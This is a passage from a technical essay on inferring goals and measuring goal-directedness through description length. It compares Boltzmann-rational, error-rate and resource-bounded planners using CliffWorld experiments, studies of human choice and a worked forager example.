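| Always approaches | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Approaches 80% of the time | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.19 |

Doubling the utility function makes the consistent mouse look more goal-directed and the other mouse's choices harder to predict than coin flips, even though it doesn't change the preferences the function represents.

A two-part code must include the fitted β, which lengthens the description. Stating β more precisely than the data can resolve wastes bits, and the usual estimate for one parameter fitted to T observations is ½ log₂ T bits. That is 3.3 bits for 100 mornings and 5 bits for 1,000. The 3.3 bits match what not knowing the error rate added to the commuter's description earlier. Fixing β would not save these bits, because the description would then have to state the scale of the utility function, which carries the same information.

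MEG does not count the bits needed to encode β. This does no harm when the policy is known exactly, but with a short record the best-fitting β partly fits chance patterns. For a system that chooses at random, the fitted model will on average appear to save about 0.7 bits over the whole record. Counting the bits for β more than cancels this saving. Another remedy is to test the fitted model on held-out choices. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents trained to navigate to coloured objects. It gives each object a score, models the choice between two objects as Boltzmann-rational, and counts how often the model correctly predicts which object of a held-out pair the agent picks more often. This test depends only on which object the agent prefers, not on how strongly, so an error in β would not affect it.

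### Utility functions that make errors cheap

Under the commuter's original utility function, leaving the umbrella at home loses 5 units on a cloudy morning, and carrying it loses half a unit on a clear one.

A record of 50 cloudy and 50 clear mornings with ten mistakes takes 47 bits under a planner with its error rate fixed at 10%, wherever the mistakes fall. With a fitted Boltzmann-rational chooser, it takes 36 bits if all ten mistakes are umbrellas carried under a clear sky, but 81 if they are all umbrellas left at home under cloud. (None of these figures includes the bits for the parameter.) In the second case, β has to drop to 0.34 to make the more serious mistakes likely enough, and the chooser then gives her a nearly 50% chance of carrying an umbrella on each clear morning, though she never does.

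If the ten cloudy mistakes stay the same but the utility function scores getting soaked at −2 instead of −10, the best action on every morning is unchanged, so nothing changes for an exact optimiser or an error-rate planner. But forgetting the umbrella under cloud now loses only 0.2 units, while carrying one under a clear sky loses 0.9, so the Boltzmann description shrinks from 81 bits to 36.

So with a Boltzmann class, descriptions are shorter when they use a utility function under which the observed mistakes lose little utility and the mistakes that never happened would have lost a lot. This makes it possible to estimate how much someone cares about each thing from the pattern of their errors, which can't be done with an error-rate planner. But the estimate can be wrong when the mistakes have another cause. If the commuter hates getting wet but is half asleep on dark mornings, the shortest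 description will wrongly imply that she hardly minds the rain.

The simple model that fitted the chess blunders fairly well is a Boltzmann-rational chooser with two utility levels, one for sound moves and one for blunders. The blunder rate rises with the share of available moves that are blunders, because each additional bad move adds its own weight to Z.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. Most of the top row between these corners is a cliff, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The utility is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

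They first took error-rate policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9 and scored them in two ways: with the environment's own utility function, and with the best function that a small neural network could find over the squares of the grid. These are some of the scores, in nats:

| ε | Environment's utility | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
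| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

MacDermott and colleagues correctly read the table as showing that goal-directedness declines as the policy gets less optimal, but the decline is strikingly steep. The optimal policy scores 37.8, and acting at random one step in ten (ε = 0.1) removes 94% of that score. An error-rate planner would still describe this behaviour very well, saving about 75% of the maximum per step if there are four moves and one is best.

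The two planners give different scores because random moves next to a cliff greatly reduce utility. The Boltzmann score depends only on average utility, and a far more random policy that stays away from the edge could presumably match the average of one that keeps falling off. The score of 2.4 therefore reflects the mismatch between the planner class and the policy as much as any lack of goal-directedness.

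The neural network avoids the problem by changing the utility function, and its score is almost eleven times as high. For instance, under a function that gave the cliff only a small penalty, the random steps would lose little utility. Counting the bits needed to state such a function would favour the environment's utility for only a few runs. A table of utilities for all 40 squares, at 5 bits each, takes 200 bits. The gain over the environment's utility is 23.7 nats, or 34 bits, per run, so the total gain exceeds the length of the table after six runs.

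In the second experiment the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | True utility | Best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With one goal square, the network finds a worse utility function than the true one, which can happen because its search may stop at a local peak. With two or more, it finds a better one. Maps of where the agent spends its time show that the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares even when four are available, so a utility function that rewards only the nearest ones predicts the agent's moves more sharply. Because fewer policies do well on this narrower function, MacDermott and colleagues conclude that doing well on it is stronger evidence of a goal.

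Here we know the agent was optimising for the wider goal region, because the researchers computed its policy from that region. Yet the wrong utility function wins, by 16.5 nats a run when there are four squares. The same problem arose with the corner-touching path in the exact optimiser's grid, under a different planner class. A utility function that specifies the particular route can give a shorter code than the true goal whenever the true goal would have allowed other routes.

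### Which variables to look at

The researcher limits the utility functions that MEG considers by listing the variables they may depend on. If the list includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that, for this reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. If the list leaves out variables that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low.

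One of their theorems complicates the choice. If a system's decisions can influence next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, the system scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. They count this as good news, because evidence of a goal can be found without looking far into the future. But it also means that a search for the highest score will never rank the distant goal above the near one, and the nearest variables are the actions themselves.

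*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that distinguishing a goal from a slightly more specific one is hard without precise definitions of both. For example, a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The essay also objects that influence diagrams, the kind of causal graph on which MEG relies, treat a single agent's utility as unaffected by other agents' decisions. Two mice racing for the same cheese have to predict each other, and methods for solving such games need exponentially more computation as the number of decisions grows.

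MacDermott and colleagues answer part of this in advance by treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a system with a low score may still have goals. They suggest either leaving out the system's actions or penalizing complicated utility functions. Leaving out the actions is simple but doesn't settle which other variables to include. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that any judgement about agency depends on prior commitments, and it names maximum entropy as a standard one.

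MEG also has practical limits. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of the behaviour is not enough. The score also depends on which situations the policy encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different places.

### Counting the same option twice

Suppose the mouse has two actions that reach the cheese, going along the north wall or the south wall, and one action that doesn't reach it. The mouse still reaches the cheese 80% of the time, but choosing uniformly at random would now succeed two times in three, so its score drops from 0.19 to 0.04. If instead one action reaches the cheese and two don't, the score rises to 0.46. The mouse's success rate is the same in each case, and the score changes only because we divided its movements into actions differently.

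Economists have long known a version of this problem. The Boltzmann formula descends from Duncan Luce's rule that people choose each option in proportion to its desirability, under which adding a copy of an option takes probability away from all the others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose paths this way. One group of participants chose between equally long paths to the left and right of an obstacle, along with a poor third path that served as an attention check, and took the left path 47.5% of the time. Another group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand one.

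Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, but the actual share was 41%. The researchers' alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each path by the number of similar paths, and predicts no change from 47.5%. The data differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though with only 37 people in the second group, this doesn't show that LESS is exactly right. Encoding each person's choice of left or right takes 1.09 bits with the Boltzmann model and 0.99 bits with LESS, compared with 1 bit if we assume a fair coin.

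The problem also affects which utility function an observer infers. If someone demonstrates a path that has many close neighbours, the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability under almost any utility function, so an observer using the model learns too little from that path and too much from paths with few neighbours. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and found that each model inferred the true utility function better when it had also generated the data. LESS is therefore the better model for inference only to the extent that people choose the way it assumes.

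Results with a real robot arm were mixed. The researchers repeatedly drew different samples of alternative paths and checked whether the inferred preferences stayed the same. LESS was generally more stable for single demonstrations in two of three tasks. The Boltzmann model was more stable when they pooled the demonstrations of all 12 users, but apparently because a few isolated paths dominated every time, so its stability doesn't necessarily indicate accuracy.

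A drawback of LESS is that someone has to decide which features make two paths similar. If people see a difference that those features omit, the model will wrongly treat the two paths as one option. LESS replaces a choice about how to count actions with a choice about how to measure similarity, and anyone describing behaviour in bits would also have to make that choice in advance.

### Noise on actions and noise on trajectories

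The paths in the user study were complete routes, whereas MEG places the randomness on each step. This makes no difference when actions have deterministic effects. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the step-by-step chooser then takes each whole trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total utility. In the two-room mouse example with β = ln 4, the two trajectories through room B have weight 4 each and those through room A have weights 4 and 1, so the mouse chooses room B with probability 8/13, the same 62% that the recursion gave. The double-counting problem therefore also applies to sequences of single actions.

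When outcomes are random, noise on actions and noise on trajectories lead to different choice probabilities. Suppose a system with β = 1 chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives +2 or −2 with equal probability. With noise on actions, only expected utility matters, and it is 0 for both options, so the system gambles half the time. With noise on trajectories, the gamble has weight ½e² + ½e⁻², or 3.76, against 1 for the safe option. The system then gambles 79% of the time, as if it could make the lucky outcome more likely. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) attributes this mistake to the agent's assumption that it has some influence over the dynamics of its environment. Holding the dynamics fixed removes the optimism and recovers the recursion that MEG uses.

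This changes which utility function gives the shortest description. Suppose a system is indifferent and takes the gamble half the time. Encoding each choice takes 1 bit with noise on actions and 1.30 bits with noise on trajectories. In the second case, adding a dislike of gambling to the utility function would shorten the description. In CliffWorld, the planner with noise on trajectories would act as if the wind were likely to blow in its favour. Noise on actions is the better default for a system that knows how its environment works, but noise on trajectories could give a shorter code for a system that really is overoptimistic. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) describes how conditioning a model on reaching a goal produces policies with this kind of optimism.

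### Ability and effort

Because MEG depends on behaviour only through the utility it achieves, it can't distinguish a system that tries hard but is bad at the task from a capable one that barely tries. Later work has mostly looked for other measures instead of extending MEG to make this distinction. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities, which the researchers estimate separately. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. For example, when the task is to build the tallest possible tower from blocks, a model that measures the blocks badly won't succeed, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with its poor measurements.

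In their gridworld study, Arghal and colleagues had to estimate the language model's action probabilities by running it repeatedly, because the probabilities it assigns to its output approach 1 once it has finished reasoning. Estimating β from the output probabilities would make nearly every model look like an exact optimiser.

Their results also show a pattern that a single value of β doesn't explain. The model's accuracy falls steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps and mainly on the larger grids. A wrong step adds about two steps to the path whether the goal is near or far, so a Boltzmann-rational chooser should make mistakes about equally often at either distance. A planner that can look only a limited number of steps ahead would do worse when the goal is far away.

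## Coding behaviour with a resource-bounded search

A resource-bounded search examines some of the possible futures, scores them with the utility function and takes the first step towards the best one it finds. The search may be limited in depth (how many steps ahead it looks), time (how many positions it examines before acting) or memory (how much of the past it can use). Most futures extend past the limit, so the search usually also needs a *heuristic*, a rough rule for estimating how good a position is without looking further.

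Suppose that every night a mouse can turn left for a crumb, worth 1, or right for a cheese, worth 3, which lies four steps away. On some nights the way to the cheese is a corridor. On others it is a maze that branches three ways at every step, so there are 3 positions one step in, 9 two steps in, 27 three steps in and 81 four steps in. The cheese is at one of those 81. A mouse that examines 16 positions before it moves, nearest first, finds the cheese in the corridor but not in the maze. On maze nights it turns left, because the crumb is the best thing it has found.

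Over 50 nights of each kind, this mouse turns right 50 times and left 50 times. An exact optimiser that values the cheese more can't produce this record. Under an error-rate planner, the record contains 50 errors in 100 choices and takes 103 bits. For a Boltzmann-rational chooser that weighs the two options by their true values, those values are 1 and 3 every night, so the best fit is β = 0, which takes 100 bits. (With the soft Q-function the fit is far worse, because the many paths through the maze earn an entropy bonus.) The resource-bounded search predicts every turn correctly, so only its budget adds to the description.

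An exact optimiser could match this behaviour if its utility function included a dislike of mazes. Putting the cheese two steps into a maze could distinguish the two explanations. The bounded search would find the cheese there, while a mouse that disliked mazes might still turn left.

### Errors that repeat

The mouse's errors are systematic, since it always makes the same mistake on the same kind of night. A noise model treats each mistake as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is better. If the utility function is known, a Boltzmann-rational model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because its prediction depends only on the current situation and not on the person's past choices. If the model gives route A a probability of 10% each day, encoding 100 days on route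 A takes 332 bits.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies. In their model, a person chooses a policy with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility, and then sticks to it. If every policy is deterministic and those that take route A together have a tenth of the probability, coding the first day's choice takes 3.3 bits and the other 99 days take none. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together, this model predicted people's actions far better than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people.

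But the policy model can predict a mistake only after that mistake has appeared in the data. A search predicts mistakes before they happen, even in mazes the mouse has never entered, so it can save bits on the first occurrence too.

Systematic mistakes can also reveal more about the utility function than perfect behaviour does. A mouse that always finds the cheese never takes the crumb, so its choices don't reveal whether it likes crumbs. The limited mouse goes for the crumb when it fails to find the cheese, which suggests that it values crumbs. *Human irrationality* (2021) found the same effect in three simulated environments. For some kinds and amounts of irrationality, an observer with the right model of it inferred the utility function better than from rational behaviour, though having the right model is a demanding condition.

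### Stating a budget or averaging over budgets

To code behaviour with this class, one first states the utility function and the search algorithm, including its heuristic. Then one either states the budget b or averages over budgets, and runs the search in each situation to get the probability of the action taken. With averaging, the length is

L(U) + L(algorithm) − log₂ Σ_b p(b) Pr(actions | U, algorithm, b).

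Suppose the mouse's search budget may be any of the ten powers of two from 2 to 1,024. Stating which one takes 3.3 bits. Budgets of 8, 16 and 32 all predict the record perfectly, so coding the record with the average of all ten budgets' predictions takes only 1.7 bits.

This assumes one budget for the whole record. If the mouse draws a new budget every night with equal odds, each night's draw has to produce the behaviour observed that night, and the record takes about 57 bits. Learning the distribution of budgets from the behaviour reduces this number but requires some extra parameters.

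*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) averages over budgets without running a separate search for each one. It uses *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and give the best answer so far. A search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so a single run gives the probabilities for every depth up to 20.

If the search is deterministic, a single action it did not predict makes the code infinitely long, as with an exact optimiser. Practical versions therefore add some randomness, either to the search itself or to the final choice of action.

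### Inferring goals with budgeted replanning

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) makes the length of the search random. The planner draws a budget, searches until it has examined that many positions, and follows the partial plan it has found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and plans again. The budget is the number of successes before the r-th failure in repeated trials that each succeed with probability q (a negative binomial distribution). The paper's standard settings, q = 0.95 and r = 2, give an average budget of 38 positions.

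The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance. A* always continues from the position with the lowest total. The noisy version chooses among successors with probability proportional to exp(−total/γ), so a small γ keeps it close to A*.

To infer a goal, the program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predict the next observation and lowers the others, and it extends a plan only when the observed behaviour reaches the plan's end. This avoids having to compute the best policy for every goal in advance.

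One test environment is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one run the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but it needed to collect two other keys first and can now never reach the gem. A model of the agent as an exact optimiser would rule out the blue gem as the goal, but the program infers that it is the goal because a short search would make this mistake.

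In another run the agent picks up one key and then turns back for a second one. A Boltzmann-rational chooser assigns considerable probability to undoing a step, so turning back is only weak evidence about the goal, and the Boltzmann model kept favouring the wrong gem. A planner that follows its plans is unlikely to turn back unless the plan requires it. Eight people watched ten such runs and estimated the agent's goal. Their average estimates correlated at 0.89 with the search model's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann model's.

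The accuracy results are less one-sided. These are the percentages of runs in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the run:

| Environment | Replanning search | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, shown the runs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Block towers that spell words | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 87 | 5 | 100 |

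The ordinary Boltzmann model did badly in the last three environments largely because its policies took too much computation to work out in full. The version in the last column knew in advance which positions to concentrate on, and it ranked the true goal first more often than the search did in every environment, but it was less confident. With the block towers, it gave the true goal a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.90 for the search. The comparison also favours the search because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the Boltzmann noise at one value in most tests instead of fitting it, and because they generated the non-optimal runs with their own planner. On runs by five human players, the search still ranked the true goal first 79% of the time for the gems and 73% for the block towers.

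### Latent inference budgets

In the planner used by Jacob and colleagues, randomness enters in the final choice. The planner searches to a limited depth, estimates the value of each action from the best position that action can lead to within that depth, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. Jacob and colleagues fit the utility function and the distribution of budgets together.

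The mouse example illustrates their argument against Boltzmann models. Under these models, the probability of an action depends on its true value but not on how hard that value is to find. Making the maze harder without lengthening its solution should therefore not change the mouse's behaviour, though it does change the behaviour of most real decision-makers.

The method was tested on simulated agents in mazes, people describing colours to one another, and chess players. In the colour game, the budget is the number of rounds a player spends reasoning about how the other player will interpret them. The figures are the percentages of next moves, or of intended colours in the colour game, that were predicted correctly.

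| Task | No search | Fitted noise or exploration | Fitted search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, simulated agents | 5 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, grouped by skill | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, grouped by player's rating | 42.1 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

The large gain in the mazes comes from agents that ran the assumed search, with depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly, while the fitted Boltzmann parameter was about the same for all five agents. This is good evidence that a Boltzmann model can miss a search limit. With human data, the advantage is less than half a percentage point, and in one case the method does worse. The comparison model in chess was also different: a tree search with a fitted exploration parameter, rather than a Boltzmann model.

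The inferred budgets are more convincing than the accuracies. In chess, they grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. The time limit is especially informative because it changes how long people can think without changing what they want. But the chess experiment doesn't test whether fitting a search model recovers the right utility function. Jacob and colleagues assumed that the players wanted to win, and trained the network that evaluates positions on about 6 million human moves before fitting the budgets.

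### When the depth may vary

In the newest work, the budget depends on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. They trained several planners on a shared utility function, each counting rewards explicitly over a different number of steps. A separate network set each planner's weight in each situation.

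The resource-bounded search raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% for the pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for the drivers, compared with a planner of unlimited foresight. The average code lengths are less favourable. They are in nats per action and exclude the bits needed to encode the models. Guessing uniformly among the five actions would give ln 5.

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
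|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Utility function, unlimited foresight | 15.67 | 4.42 |
| Utility function, one fixed depth | 2.11 | 2.68 |
| Utility function, depth varies | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Rule based on time to collision | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Direct imitation | 0.95 | 0.62 |

Limiting the search depth makes the code much shorter, but even the best planner barely improves on chance. A simple rule based on how soon a car will arrive, with no utility function, does much better, so by the compression standard these people look more like devices than agents.

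That conclusion is premature, because a model can have a good first guess and still produce a long code if it gives almost no probability to the other actions. The planners here seem badly overconfident in this way. Mixing in a 10% chance of a random action would give every action a probability of at least 2%, so none would take more than 3.9 nats to encode. Nobody has reported the comparison with this correction. Letting the search depth differ in every situation also lengthens the description, because it amounts to a long list of budgets, and the network that supplies them has to be included.

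*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents goals as short computer programs, whose length is easy to count. A robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils into a pot upright and in order of size. A vision-language model proposes programs that might express the demonstrator's intention, and a planner with limited computing time scores how rational the demonstration would be under each. The robot then runs the best program on new objects. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of robots without planner-based scoring after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from limiting the planner, because the robots used for comparison had no planner-based scoring at all.

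### Simple policies and short memories

A system may also prefer policies that are simple to carry out, even when it could compute better ones. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, define a planner that maximises

total utility − w × K(actions),

where K(actions) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the action sequence and w sets how much complexity matters. If w is small enough, the planner picks the simplest of the optimal sequences.

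The usual method of planning backwards from the last step doesn't work here because complexity can't be split into a part for the current action and a part for the rest. A ninth step to the right adds almost no complexity after eight others, but the same step adds a full two bits in an irregular sequence. One of the two algorithms therefore finds all the optimal actions first, ignoring complexity, and then searches among them for a simple sequence. The other divides the journey into stages and limits the complexity of each.

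This planner changes which utility function best compresses the path along the edges of the 10-by-10 grid, nine steps right and then nine up. Under an exact optimiser, coding the path with "reach the top right corner" takes 15.6 bits, more than with a utility function that also includes the bottom right corner. If the planner instead chooses with equal probability among the four simplest routes (the two along the edges and the two staircases), the simpler utility function takes 8.6 bits and gives the shorter code.

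Most of this improvement, however, comes from the simplicity of the route rather than from goals. "Nine right, nine up" takes about 10 bits to encode directly as two directions and two counts. The saving is less than 2 bits against a baseline that favours simple sequences, compared with 27 bits against uniform chance. The choice of programming language also affects which routes count as simplest, and can easily change their ranking when sequences are this short.

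Limits on memory can make it best to act at random. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver has to turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns, she leaves at the first exit, and if she never turns, she misses both. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, so her best policy is to toss a fair coin each time. McGregor and colleagues show that this is the only optimal policy for a system with a single memory state.

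Their theorem that a random policy can't be uniquely optimal doesn't apply to this case. A driver who tosses a coin at every exit sometimes continues past one exit and turns at a later one, which no deterministic policy without memory, or mixture of such policies, can do. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done never has a strict reason to randomise, even when it can't observe everything.

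Memory limits therefore let a planner predict uneven odds without a noise parameter. If the driver needs the fifth exit, her best probability of continuing is 4/5, which maximises p⁴(1 − p). Her choices then take 0.72 bits each on average, the shortest possible code for an 80–20 split. An exact optimiser with unlimited memory couldn't match this code length.

The driver's beliefs are harder to describe. As *Formalising the intentional stance 1* points out, her policy doesn't fit an agent that starts with beliefs and updates them consistently. Such a driver would know after the first exit that the next one was hers. The planner therefore has to compare whole policies of the permitted kind instead of working out the best action at each step.

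### Charging for computation

A search budget limits how much computation the planner may use, but the description length so far contains no charge for using it. Levin's time-charged complexity adds one:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of [length(p) + log₂ time(p)].

The logarithm comes from the time it takes to find the program. If all programs run side by side and each program of length ℓ gets a share 2^−ℓ of the computer's time, a program that needs t steps finishes after about 2^ℓ × t steps in total. The base-2 logarithm of that total is ℓ + log₂ t. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) shows that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt solves any search problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor.

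The *speed prior* turns the same idea into probabilities. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives a version in which each program has weight 2^−length divided by its running time, and the probability of an output is the sum of the weights of all programs that produce it.

Suppose a robot moves around a grid of 1,024 cells with four possible moves in each. Here are three ways to describe its policy, with invented but not unreasonable numbers:

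| Description | Length | Running time | Length plus time charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | 2,048 bits | 2¹⁰ steps | 2,058 bits |
| Simulation of how the robot came about | 150 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ steps | 250 bits |
| Target cell plus search procedure | 210 bits | 2¹⁴ steps | 224 bits |

Judged by length alone, the simulation is the best description of the behaviour, much as Dennett's Martians could predict humans without attributing goals to them. With a penalty for computation time, the goal is the best description, because it is far shorter than the lookup table and far faster to run than the simulation. The penalty doesn't rule out degenerate planner-goal pairs, since looking up a stored policy is quick.

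The penalty for search time is also mild, because doubling the search for every move adds only one bit to the description of the whole record, however long the record is. In a chess game of 80 moves, counting both sides, with 30 options at each, searching every line to the end takes about 2³⁹³ steps, which adds about 393 bits. A planner that did this and shortened the description by 0.4 bits a move would offset the penalty in about 1,000 moves, though no computer could ever run it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts Levin's approach with a stricter one, in which somebody chooses a time limit in advance and only programs that meet it are considered.

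### Planning for free

Orseau and colleagues warned earlier that penalising only devices for running time may make everything look like an agent, because "the agent can use the Bellman equation for free". The Bellman equation gives the value of an action in terms of the values of the actions that may follow it, and solving it for every position accounts for most of the computation in planning.

The proposed correction weights a utility function of length ℓ by 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, so naming one of the four balloons would take 4 bits instead of 2. But if solving the grid takes a thousand times as long as looking up the moves in a table, a consistent time penalty would add 10 bits. That would eliminate the goal-based description's 9.9-bit advantage in the straight run to the magenta balloon and reduce its advantage in the long detour from 16.6 bits to 6.6.

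Doubling the length of the utility function is a poor substitute for a time penalty, because length has little to do with how hard the planning is. For example, "win at chess" is short but requires an enormous search, while a long list of someone's favourite ice creams requires almost none.

There may be a better reason for the factor of two. Filan and colleagues prove that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior gives a program a weight of roughly 2^(−2 × length) divided by its running time, so it already counts every bit of a device's program twice. Counting every bit of the utility function twice would treat agents and devices the same way on length, though there would still be no penalty for planning time.

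The straightforward solution is to run an actual search and penalise each step it takes. The measure then accounts for planning, but it also depends on how efficient the chosen search is. Using the full speed prior is impractical. The version by Filan and colleagues takes doubly exponential time to compute, so any real baseline has to approximate it.

### How many choices a search involves

An error-rate planner and a Boltzmann-rational chooser each have one adjustable number. Besides its budget, a resource-bounded search has an algorithm, a heuristic, an order for examining options, a rule for when to replan and a rule for what to do when time runs out. Changing any of these can change the behaviour even when the utility function and budget stay the same.

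What a planner does when it runs out of time can change the results substantially. *Depth or Description?* (2026) tested planners that choose which information to acquire, with a cap on the number of steps they may consider. One planner looked three moves ahead but fell back on its one-move answer whenever it couldn't finish. At a cap of 4,096 steps, it did 38 percentage points worse on one task than a planner that looked only two moves ahead. Finishing the two-move search first and keeping its answer as the fallback fixed this. With larger caps the original planner came out ahead, but only because the most useful item happened to be first on its list.

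When a planner replans also affects how well it performs. In a robot-control task from *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), planning only once succeeded in 70 of 144 attempts, while replanning repeatedly with the same total amount of search succeeded in 52. Replanning did better in other comparisons in the paper, where total search was not held equal.

For inferring goals, the heuristic may matter most. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated block-tower runs with a cruder heuristic than the one their inference program used, the program ranked the true goal first in 43% of cases instead of 87%. Some of that drop occurred because the cruder planner behaved erratically. But in the gem maze, runs generated with a better heuristic than the program's were easier to interpret, and accuracy rose from 73% to 90%.

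Ten yes-or-no decisions about the search take 10 bits to state if a complete list of the alternatives is fixed before anyone looks at the behaviour, and compressing a record of a few hundred actions can easily save that many bits. But no such list exists for search algorithms. A researcher who tries a hundred variants and reports the one that compresses best should add at least 6.6 bits for the selection, and more if the hundred came from a larger set that nobody wrote down.

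## A worked comparison: the same behaviour, different winning utilities

Suppose a forager makes 100 choices, each between two places that offer some food and some water. The table compares the place it goes to with the place it passes up.

| Number of choices | Food, compared with the other place | Water, compared with the other place |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | +2 | +2 |
| 20 | +2 | +0.2 |
| 20 | +2 | −0.2 |
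| 15 | −2 | +2 |

In the last 15 choices, the forager goes to a place one step away with 1 unit of food and 2 of water instead of a place four steps away with 3 units of food and no water. In the other 85 choices, both places are two steps away.

The numbers in this example are invented. The candidate utility functions are "food" and "water", where more is always better. Each takes 10 bits to state, the same as naming one of 1,024 equally likely quantities. The baseline treats each choice as a coin flip, which takes 1 bit, or 100 bits for all 100 choices.

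### Coding the choices

If we assume the forager is an exact optimiser, one violation is enough to rule out a utility function. It passes up the larger amount of food 15 times and the larger amount of water 20 times, so neither utility function fits.

With an error-rate planner, the food utility fits best at an error rate of 15%. The 85 choices that follow it take 0.234 bits each and the 15 that violate it take 2.737 bits each, for a total of 61.0 bits. The water utility fits best at an error rate of 20%, and the record then takes 72.2 bits, the same as the commuter's record of 100 mornings with 20 exceptions. Food therefore wins by 11.2 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 2,400 to 1.

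For food, a Boltzmann-rational chooser gives the same result as the error-rate planner. The two places always differ by 2 units of food, so each β corresponds to one error rate. The best β is 0.87, which makes the forager choose the larger amount of food 85% of the time, and the record again takes 61.0 bits.

For water, the differences vary in size, so the two planners give different results. The best β is about 2.42, and the bits add up as follows:

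| Choices | Probability of the observed choice | Bits per choice | Bits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with 2 units more water | 0.992 | 0.011 | 0.7 |
| 20 with 0.2 units more | 0.62 | 0.69 | 13.9 |
| 20 with 0.2 units less | 0.38 | 1.39 | 27.8 |
| Total | | | 42.4 |

We can check β because the fit is best when the observed system and the chooser get the same expected utility. The forager gets 4 units less water than it could have, because it gives up 0.2 units 20 times. A chooser with this β also falls 4 units short on average, losing about 1 unit on choices with large differences and 3 on those with small ones.

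Water now wins by 18.6 bits, or odds of about 400,000 to 1. The forager violates "water" more often than "food", but it loses hardly any water when it does, while it loses 2 units each time it violates "food". Water would still win, taking 57 bits, if the small differences were 1 unit instead of 0.2. Food would win only if they were larger than about 1.2 units.

MEG also favours water. On the definition by MacDermott and colleagues, the forager scores 0.39 bits a choice for food and 0.58 for water.

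The size of errors matters in real data too. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared theories of why people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after the other. Some versions of the theories only specified which choices were allowed and treated all other choices as equally wrong. Even the best of these needed more bits to encode the data than using no theory. Only the versions with random utility, a family that includes the Boltzmann formula, compressed the data.

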